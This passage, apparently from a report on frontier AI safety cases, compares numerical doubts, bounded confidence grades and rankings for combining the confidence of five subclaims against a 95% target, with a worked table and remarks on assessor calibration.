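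A simple protection is to collect the assessors' figures before telling them how the budget is divided. The developer should also decide on any adjustments before calculating the total. Reviewers can then check whether later revised figures cluster just above the required level.

### Numbers, grades or a ranking

Feakins and colleagues say that most analyses in frontier AI safety cases are qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly on systems this uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby cite surveys and interviews of practitioners in other fields, in which few participants were enthusiastic about numerical confidence and some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

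The alternatives are easier to judge when applied to the five subclaims from the worked example, which had doubts of 7% for coverage, 10% for elicitation, 5% for effort, 0.5% for the score and 8% for persistence. Here, "high" confidence means at most 1% doubt, "medium" means more than 1% and up to 10%, and "low" means more than 10%.

| Method | Result for the five subclaims | Does the argument meet a 95% target? |
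|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Doubts add up to 30.5% | Not shown |
| Grades | One high, four medium, so the doubts add up to between 4% and 41% | Can't tell |
| Ranking by doubt | Elicitation, persistence, coverage, effort, score | Can't tell |

A ranking is the easiest to produce and is enough to show which subclaims are most in doubt. It can't support a release decision, because the ranking would be the same if every doubt were a tenth as large. The total doubt would then be 3.05%, and the argument would pass.

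Grades with stated limits can sometimes show whether an argument meets its confidence target. Five subclaims graded high have at most 5% doubt in total, which meets the target, while a single low grade means the target is missed. Four medium grades, as in the table, don't determine whether it is met. An assessor using these grades has to distinguish only 1% doubt from 10%. Fewer than 50 claims with known outcomes would be enough to test that ability, compared with thousands for distinguishing 0.7% from 1%.

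The limits have to tighten as the number of subclaims grows, since twenty subclaims graded high could have 20% doubt in total. To meet a 95% target with that many subclaims, "high" would have to mean no more than 0.25% doubt. A developer can support a figure like that by counting failures in a test, but probably not by asking an expert whether the test was the right one.
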